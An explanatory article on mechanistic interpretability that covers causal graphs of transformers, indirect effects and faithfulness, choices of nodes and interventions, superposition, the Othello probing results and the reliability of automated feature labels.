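# Explaining neural networks with causal graphs: interpretable nodes, hypothesis-free search and what each costs

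## Neural networks as causal graphs

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network takes from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the network's internals. Its results are often causal graphs, in which nodes represent parts or states of the network and arrows show which nodes influence which others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, even treats mechanistic interpretability and the extraction of causal graphs as the same activity.

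Some methods of building a causal graph give nodes with a plain meaning, such as "the subject is plural", but they need a prior guess about the mechanism, labelled data or a lot of computation. Other methods need no prior guess but often return nodes that nobody can interpret. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this trade-off and calls for methods that improve on both sides at once.

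### The parts of a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns it.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer in turn then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

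Each layer adds to the stream through its attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the current token. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Most people call the entries of the longer vector neurons, though some papers use the word for an entry of any of these vectors. A part's activation is its value on a given input.

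Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. A head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly because its contribution is still in the sum. This is useful for analysis, but it is also why the graph has so many edges.

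### A causal model with nothing hidden

In causal inference, a model consists of variables, a function for each variable that fixes its value from some of the others, and a set of outside variables whose values come from a probability distribution (Pearl, 2012, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*). The model's causal graph has an arrow to each variable from the ones its function uses.

Someone studying a neural network already has those functions, since they are the program, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer them from data. One section of *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is headed "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input text corresponds to the outside variables, and the activations and output are the variables inside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also counts the distribution of inputs as part of the model. By that definition, arithmetic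 prompts and factual questions give two different causal models of the same network, so choosing the prompts also means choosing which behaviour to explain.

McGrath and colleagues describe the researcher's position as almost the opposite of the one in ordinary causal analysis. The researcher knows every parameter of the model, can read every variable at once, and can intervene at will, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

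So a complete graph takes no extra work to get, but it explains very little. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the most literal explanation, a trace of the whole computation on one input. They think this is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, even though it amounts to a formal proof that the input produces the output.

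Much of the difficulty is the size of the graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each head can feed any head in a later layer through three separate inputs: the query and key, which set the attention weights, and the value, which supplies the content. These connections alone give 28,512 possible edges (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Adding the MLPs and giving every component a separate node at each token position raises the count to an average of about 593,000 on one set of short test sentences, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which also reports 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead treats states of the residual stream as nodes and the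 operations on them as edges, which gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. These totals are not really comparable because the papers count different things.

Removing the unimportant edges has limited benefit. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Kervadec and colleagues found that roughly 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. In a graph of five million edges, that still leaves about 5,000.

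At the other extreme, a researcher can draw the whole network as a single node between input and output, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls the trivial causal model. This graph is correct but useless as an explanation. A useful explanation has to fall between the two extremes, and its level of detail depends on what the researcher treats as a node, which could be a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space, a whole layer, or some grouping of these. An edge from node A to node B in an explanation should mean that changing A does change B, not just that A could affect B, which is all an edge means in the computation graph.

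### Interventions and the indirect effect

To establish an edge between two nodes, a researcher changes the first and checks whether the second changes. Pearl's do-operator, $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, formalizes this intervention by replacing the function that normally sets $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a neural network, the researcher runs an input, overwrites one activation partway through, and lets the later layers compute with the new value. This is called patching if the new value is the node's activation on another input, and ablation if the aim is to remove the node's information, for example by substituting zero or the node's average activation.

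The standard measure of the result, the indirect effect, comes from work on medicine and policy. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) defines it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also act on the disease. To find how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. This is rarely feasible with people because it requires observing the same patient both treated and untreated, but with a network it takes three runs.

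Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ an alternative, $m$ some number computed from the output, and $a'$ the activation that node $a$ takes on $x'$. Then

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big) - m(x)$$

Mueller's example is subject-verb agreement. A competent model should give "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". Let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and let the node be one attention head. The logits below are invented.

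| Run | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | 5.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| "The managers" | 1.5 | 5.5 | +4.0 |
| "The manager", with the head's activation from "The managers" | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |

The head's indirect effect is −0.5 − (−3.0) = 2.5. Swapping the whole sentence moves $m$ by 7.0, so patching this one head produces a little over a third of that change. The model would still predict "is", but by a much smaller margin.

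Papers define and name this quantity differently, which makes them harder to compare. The formula above follows *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The survey by Mueller and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order, which would give −2.5 here. McGrath and colleagues call this the node's total effect because they start from the node and count everything downstream of it. The effect is indirect relative to the input, whose influence passes through the node.

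A large indirect effect is good evidence that a node matters, but a small one is weaker evidence that it does not. Another node may have the same function, and changing the first node in a chain of edges does not always affect the last.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that a researcher holds responsible for one behaviour. The usual way to find one is to score nodes or edges by their effects and keep those above a threshold. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

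$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the network with all its components ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the whole network on $m$. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that on "The manager" the whole network gives −3.0, the fully ablated network +0.5, and the circuit −2.3. Faithfulness is then (−2.3 − 0.5) / (−3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

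The ratio can exceed 1, for example when the circuit leaves out components that work against the network's answer. It also depends on the ablation method. Marks and colleagues replace each node's activation with its average over the dataset, while the benchmark mainly patches in activations from an alternative input, so the same circuit may score differently under the two methods. The entire network, treated as a circuit, scores a perfect 1, so the ratio means little unless the circuit's size is also reported.

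A high score means only that a circuit's output matches the network's, even when the circuit is small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this behavioural faithfulness from what they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer.

### The trade-off as Mueller stated it

The faithfulness ratio doesn't depend on whether a person can interpret the nodes, which is the gap Mueller points to. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* is mostly about other difficulties with interventions. Two paragraphs of its discussion cover the trade-off, and they give a judgement about the methods of 2024 that is not based on measurements.

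On this account, methods with interpretable nodes tend to be less flexible because they take more effort and computation. In a sparse feature circuit, for example, the nodes are learned features, which are directions in activation space that are each active on few inputs. A separately trained module called a sparse autoencoder finds these features. Training the autoencoders takes a lot of effort and computation, and they may no longer fit the model after someone fine-tunes, prunes or edits it. Mueller co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, so this is partly self-criticism. However, the training only has to be done once, because other people can reuse the autoencoders after their release. How much that helps presumably depends on how many people want to study the same unmodified model.

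The other example is distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation vector plays the role of a variable that the researcher has named in advance. Its drawback is that the researcher must start with a hypothesis about how the network does the task. If the hypothesis is wrong, the researcher cannot tell from the score how it is wrong, and correcting it may be hard when the network solves the problem in a way no person would.

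More flexible methods start without a hypothesis, but in Mueller's words they "often yield causal graphs with uninterpretable nodes". Neurons, for example, can be hard to label because, as Barez and colleagues describe, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. Mueller therefore asks for Pareto improvements, which would improve at least one of interpretability, computational efficiency and labour efficiency without worsening the others.

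These examples do not quite fit a single trade-off between readable nodes and hypothesis-free search. Sparse feature circuits aim for readable nodes without a hypothesis about the mechanism, but they need more computation. Distributed alignment search relies on prior knowledge instead.

### One task by two routes

The choice between "is" and "are" is small enough to set the approaches next to each other.

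| | Starting from a hypothesis | Starting without one |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher supplies | Sentence pairs, an output to compare, and a variable "number" with a rule for using it | Sentence pairs and an output measure |
| The computer looks for | A part of the activations that plays the role of "number" | Nodes and edges with a large effect on the measure |
| The graph | Noun → number → verb, with a location for "number" | A subgraph of heads and MLPs |
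| Work left over | Finding the fault if the match is poor | Finding out what each node does |

In the left-hand column, the researcher first writes a high-level causal model, here a small algorithm that reads the subject noun, sets "number" to singular or plural, and outputs "is" or "are". Changing "number" from singular to plural changes the output from "is" to "are". Distributed alignment search then picks a layer and a token position and looks for a subspace of the residual stream with the same property, so that copying its contents from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager" makes the network output "are". If interventions on the algorithm and on the network produce matching outputs across many input pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The middle node, "number", is interpretable because the researcher named it before the search began.

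The search in the right-hand column requires no hypothesis about grammatical number. A program computes the indirect effect of every head and MLP, or estimates them all from gradients, and discards whatever falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the edges. The result might be that a head in layer 4 feeds the MLP in layer 7, which feeds the output. It takes a separate investigation to find out whether that head carries grammatical number, the presence of a final "s", or something with no English name. Running the same search over learned features gives the researcher more evidence about what each node represents, since each feature comes with the texts on which it is active, but the features have to be trained first.

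Mueller and colleagues separate the two kinds of work in their benchmark, with one track for locating circuits and another for locating causal variables. They also note that the alternative input largely defines the task, which makes this distinction less sharp. "The manager" and "The managers" differ mainly in grammatical number, so choosing that pair determines which difference the search can find. A "hypothesis-free" search therefore needs no guess about the mechanism, but the researcher still picks the behaviour, the data and the output measure.

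## Choosing the nodes and telling whether they are interpretable

Which parts of a network make the best nodes depends on what the causal graph is for.

### Purposes and criteria

Mueller and colleagues say a causal graph can be built to explain a behaviour, to verify a hypothesis about the mechanism, or to locate an ability in the network in order to edit or steer it. Suppose a model refuses a request. A researcher explaining the refusal wants to know whether it depended on a concept of toxicity or on something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A researcher verifying a hypothesis already has a proposed answer and tests how well it fits. A researcher who only wants the model to refuse less often needs to find the part of the network that controls refusal, but doesn't need to know what that part represents.

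Four criteria apply to all three purposes, though how much each one matters depends on the purpose. A graph should be sparse (use little of the computation graph), general (hold for a wide range of data), selective (account for the behaviour in question and little else) and faithful (match the original network).

| Purpose | What matters most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour | All four criteria, and human understandability | |
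| Verifying a hypothesis | Sparsity, generality, selectivity and counterfactual faithfulness | Understandability, which depends on the hypothesis and not on the method |
| Localizing or editing | Success at the edit itself, then sparsity and generality | Understandability, and faithfulness, which a successful edit satisfies trivially |

A hypothesis is counterfactually faithful if it correctly predicts how the network's output changes when a researcher intervenes on one part of the mechanism. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of paired interventions on which the network and the hypothesis give the same output.

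The other criteria are harder to measure than faithfulness and sparsity. Testing generality requires examples unlike those used to build the graph, and these may have to be assembled by hand. Few studies measure selectivity, because researchers assume that it follows from faithfulness and sparsity. Understandability is the hardest to measure, and Mueller and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do so reliably.

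### Kinds of node, from coarse to fine

GPT-2 small gives an idea of the numbers. The MLP in each of its 12 layers has 3,072 neurons.

| Kind of node | How many | Can one list them all? | How readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12, or 36 counting attention and MLP outputs separately | Yes | Poor |
| Attention heads | 144 | Yes | Usually poor, since most have several roles |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | Yes, but testing each one is slow in large models | Often poor |
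| Sets of neurons | About $2^{36{,}864}$ | Only in theory | Sometimes better than single neurons |
| Subspaces | Infinite | No | Good if the hypothesis is right |
| Single directions | Infinite | No, but training can supply a finite list | Often the best |
| Non-linear features | No settled way to count | No | Little studied |

Layers are easy to search over, but using them as nodes explains little about the mechanism. Everything the network computes from an input passes through each layer, so patching in a layer's entire output from another input gives the same result as running the network on that other input. Layers are still useful for narrowing a search, and they can be enough for editing.

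An attention head's output is a vector, and inspecting it rarely shows what the head does. A neuron's activation is a single number, which makes it the smallest natural unit of the network. Some neurons have a clear role. For example, researchers found neurons in a translation model that track tense, gender or number, and confirmed these roles by intervening on the neurons.

A set of neurons can represent a concept that no single neuron does. However, GPT-2 small has about 679 million pairs of MLP neurons, and the number of possible sets of any size has more than 11,000 digits. Each neuron in a set also has roles other than helping to represent the concept.

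Directions and subspaces avoid this by mixing neurons in any proportion. A direction is a weighted sum of activations,

$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ vary with the input while the weights and the constant $b$ stay fixed. A subspace combines several directions, and finding one for a named variable usually takes a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder needs none, and learns a finite list of single directions from unlabelled activations. In both cases the weights come from a separate training procedure, so they may pick out something that the network itself doesn't use.

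Some information may not lie along any direction. For example, a network can encode a feature in the length of a vector, regardless of the vector's direction. Most causal work has used only linear nodes, and Mueller and colleagues would like to see more work on nonlinear ones.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space that involves many neurons.

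Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. It can space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Animal name | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| One-digit number | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 has the same activation for capitalized words and for animal names, so someone studying that neuron alone could not tell the two apart. The concepts are still separable using all the activations. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the animal-name row and adding the results gives 1 for an animal name and −0.5 for either of the other concepts.

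The scheme works only if few concepts occur at once. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can fit far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Using directions as nodes does not help much if the researcher looks for the wrong variable. The standard example is a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. The network saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

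Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations encode the state of the board. They trained probes, small classifiers that take an activation vector and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only use directions, had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with an extra non-linear layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. These results suggested that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

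In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white.

In hindsight this makes sense, because the network predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each. The prediction depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and their colour is irrelevant. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so working out the colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is. A weighted sum of the two can't do this, because the effect of each depends on the other.

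A probe shows only that information is present, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no intervention. The more complicated edits based on non-linear probes averaged 0.12.

A later recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), suggests that the linear black/white probe was not reading the true board at all. It compares probes with a baseline that uses where discs were placed but leaves out every flip. The network's activations did not improve accuracy over this baseline for black and white (a change of −0.001), but improved it by 0.180 for mine and yours. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess models.

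Even the better variables are incomplete. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found a direction for discs flipped on the current move. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts underlying the linear directions.

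### Labelling nodes automatically

Directions from a sparse autoencoder come without names. There can be tens of thousands of them, so language models do most of the work of describing them:

1. Run the network on a large body of text, record the node's activation on every token, and collect the excerpts with the highest values.
2. Show these excerpts to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "days of the week".
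3. Give a second model the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict where the node is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the original version, called simulation, the second model predicts a number for every token. The score of a description $E$ for a node $n$ is then the correlation between predicted and true activations, which *NeuronScope* (2026) writes as

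$$\mathrm{Score}(E) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{a}_n(x \mid E),\; a_n(x)\big).$$

There are simpler variants. The task in detection is to judge whether the node is active anywhere in an excerpt, while in fuzzing it is to judge whether marked tokens fit the description. A purity test shows whether high activations occur only on the concept described.

### Early results on neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the largest set of labels then available, which GPT-4 had written for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each neuron, they tested sentences that should activate it according to the label, and searched a corpus for text that did activate it.

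The neurons were active on 64% of the test sentences that fitted their labels (a precision of 0.64). Half of the text that activated the neurons did not fit their labels (a recall of 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was not active on "Thursday" in a test sentence, but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The simulation scores could be high despite these errors because each neuron was scored on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". All five top excerpts contain "2000", so the label looks perfect unless "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

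Choosing a different metric only helps if it can detect both missing and extra concept labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests metrics by deleting correct labels from the data or adding false ones, either of which should lower the score. On the final layer of GPT-2 small, recall fell in 98% of the cases with missing labels but in none of those with extra labels. Precision fell in every case with extra labels but in only 47% of those with missing ones. Like recall, showing a judge only the top excerpts fails to reveal when a label is far too broad, since such a label still fits them all.

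Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their labels implied. For a neuron labelled with years, they would take a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", insert the neuron's activation from a prompt with another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no causal effect.

The trouble may lie partly in the neurons rather than the labels, since no short description can fit a neuron with several unrelated roles. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some evidence for this. On an automated labelling test where guessing scores 0.5, neurons in an ordinary small transformer averaged 0.565. Neurons averaged 0.866 in a transformer that allows only a few to be active at once, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width.

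### What current labelling scores measure

Researchers now mostly label features from sparse autoencoders, and use the scores to compare autoencoders. These comparisons are unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected all four scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

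Average scores hide much of this because they stay fairly stable while the scores of individual features rise and fall. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Someone who picks nodes for a causal graph by their interpretability score may therefore be picking almost at random.

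A high score may also have little to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The software that builds these tests marks an average of 3.6 tokens in excerpts where the feature is inactive and 1.9 where it is active. A rule based only on the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

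That rule relied on being told in advance how many marks the inactive excerpts have. A variant without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 held-out GPT-2 features, against 0.844 for the language models, though it had no clear advantage on a small set of Gemma features. The labels do contain some information about the features. On natural text without these cues, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations, compared with 0.013 for predictions from shuffled labels.

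Chen found that the level of a score is weak evidence about the label, but did not find that published rankings of features are wrong. The proposed remedy is to report each score next to the best score that a rule can get without reading the label. The real label, but not a shuffled one, should score higher than that rule.

Another way to test a label is to write new text from it and check whether the feature becomes active. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a feature whose default Neuronpedia label mentions coding syntax and web development. A sentence about HTML written from that label produced no activation. Their own label named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 21% with the default labels to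 40% with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% with labels from a model that He and colleagues trained on feedback from this kind of test.

Even an accurate label can leave out the limits of what a feature responds to. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and whose labels described its content. Serbian can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters, which allows a test that changes only the script. In a late layer, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of the Serbian versions (34.6% in Cyrillic and 25.6% in Latin). One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" missed a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier only in Serbian Cyrillic.

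Selecting features by their response to English and Russian probably exaggerates the gap between languages, as Karne points out, but it cannot explain the gap between the two scripts.

Averages over features also usually give every feature equal weight, which is a weakness because some features are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the ten most frequent features supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. The features with the largest shares were also systematically less interpretable. This matters for causal graphs because a few dominant features can account for much of the explanation.

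None of these tests can be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody knows what a learned feature really represents. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, therefore built a benchmark from 84 partly synthetic circuits, with 163 annotations of what individual components do. Their agent proposes an explanation for a component, checks it with interventions and revises it. It produced useful explanations with all four language models tested, though no model was best throughout. They also applied it to an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, but naturally trained networks like this one are a harder case.

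### Studies with people

Automated scores are a substitute for human judgement, so it matters whether people agree with them and with each other. *RouterInterp* (2026) had two people and a language model judge the same labelled examples. The two people agreed 81% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between people and the model was 0.60. The model was about as consistent with people as they were with each other, though their own agreement was fairly low.

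*C²R* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Three annotators judged 30 features and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of predictions. Both studies are small, though, and the 97.3% is not corrected for chance. The correlation between the human and model scores was 0.74.

In the largest recent study with people, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants about learned features in six vision models. They first found a flaw in the usual test, which shows people images that activate a feature strongly or weakly and asks which of two new images activates it. When they replaced the strong examples with middling ones that carried almost no information, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, above the 50% expected by chance. People can apparently eliminate the wrong answer without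 understanding the feature, much as Chen's rule can succeed without using the label.

In their own test, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labelled images, but they located those features least accurately and their descriptions of them agreed least. A researcher's feeling of having understood a node is therefore weak evidence that they have understood it.

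These participants also saw mainly examples that activate the feature. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead had people judge labels for vision models across the full range of inputs, and chose the most informative images to keep the number of ratings manageable.

### Are the variables subjective?

The Othello example illustrates a more general objection. Causal inference can be used to work out how a given set of variables affect each other, but it includes no procedure for choosing the variables. Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would lose weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects. Similarly, whether an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful, which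 in practice a person decides by looking at examples.

Critics who take this line add that hypothesis-free methods only move the researcher's choice to a different stage. Someone training a sparse autoencoder chooses the data, the number of features and a penalty that favours sparse directions, then checks whether the results look sensible. If the critics are right, causal variables are unavoidably subjective, however precise the interventions.

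A feature's label can be tested by checking whether its predictions hold. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. They consider it weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Strong support requires tests on difficult near-misses and counterexamples, and the label must distinguish the feature from similar ones.

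This answers the stronger version of the objection, which says that any choice of variables is as good as another. Nobody derived the labels "mine" and "yours" from a formal theory, but anyone who prefers "black" and "white" can rerun the probes with those labels and see which pair does better.

The test itself still requires some judgement. To test the label "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues had to decide that 2000 and 2003 count. Zhang and Wang also note that the evidence for a single meaning depends on how finely one divides concepts, on the data, and on the models that write and judge the labels. Researchers can let others challenge these choices by publishing the definition of each variable, the examples that people used to check it, and the code.

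A label that passes such tests describes when a node is active, which is not enough to place the node in a causal graph. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's role in the mechanism as a separate claim that needs evidence from interventions.

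## Choosing the intervention, and what single interventions miss

A node's measured effect depends partly on what the researcher puts in place of its activation.

### What to put in a node's place

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that make a model prefer "is" to "are" after "The key". Mueller and colleagues describe the main options:

| Replacement value | What it finds | Main weakness |
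|---|---|---|
| The neuron's activation on "The keys" | Neurons sensitive to grammatical number | Overlooks neurons that the task needs but that don't register the difference |
| Its activation on a random input | Neurons with any information the model needs | Results vary with the input drawn |
| Its average activation | The same | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Zero | The same | Zero may be far from the neuron's normal value |
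| Its own activation plus random noise | Neurons with any effect on the output | Results vary with the noise and are hard to interpret |

Patching from a minimally different input is the most precise intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the nodes that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds the nodes that represent the language. However, this misses anything the two prompts share. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will not find nodes that represent "political leader", or nodes that make the answer a country. Someone also has to write the prompt pairs, which is easy for singular and plural but harder for a variable with many values.

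Ablation needs no pairs and finds more nodes, but it also removes information that has little to do with the task. Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "The dog", although we learn almost nothing from this neuron about how the model handles agreement in general.

The ablations have different flaws. Setting activations to zero is arbitrary for most neurons but reasonable for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs. Replacing activations with their average can produce a combination that never occurs. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is its centre. Using activations from a random input gives realistic values but noisy measurements, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. The results of adding noise depend heavily on the amount. Heimersheim and Nanda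 report that slightly less noise than the method's original study used can leave the model able to answer correctly.

These replacements also differ in strength, even for the same neuron. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on a common scale for pairs of inputs with opposite answers. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the other input, and 0 is halfway between. On this scale, zero ablation can be mild or extreme, depending on the pair of inputs. If a neuron's activations on the two inputs are 4 and −2, setting it to zero is a dose of −1/3, a little past halfway. If they are 4 and 2, setting it to zero is a dose of −3, which is twice as large a change as swapping in the activation from the other input.

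### Breaking a working run or restoring a broken one

The indirect effect, as defined earlier, measures how much a patch from the alternative input disrupts the answer in a run on the original input. This is called noising, and it shows whether the patched node is necessary. Denoising shows whether a node is sufficient, by testing whether a patch from the original input restores the answer in a run on the alternative input.

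Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the alternative input consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace".

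Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a follow-up that Mueller co-wrote, work out how the two results are related. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the alternative, $a_x$ and $a_{x'}$ the node's activations on them, and $m$ a measure that is high when the model gives the right answer for $x$. Then

$$\underbrace{m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{x'}))}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{m(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_x)) - m(x')}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{interaction}$$

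The interaction is the part of a node's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is zero if the node's effect on the output adds to that of the rest of the network, and it tends to be small when the two inputs are similar. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the inputs differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996).

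Noising and denoising scores were much less correlated on indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the alternative prompt contained three different names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. One of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, had the highest denoising score of all 144 heads (2.58) but a noising score of only 0.29.

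Denoising also misses parts of the circuit. Nine heads in the circuit help the model detect that a name is repeated. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high, because restoring one of these heads has little effect while the heads that depend on it are still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

### Two causes that hide each other

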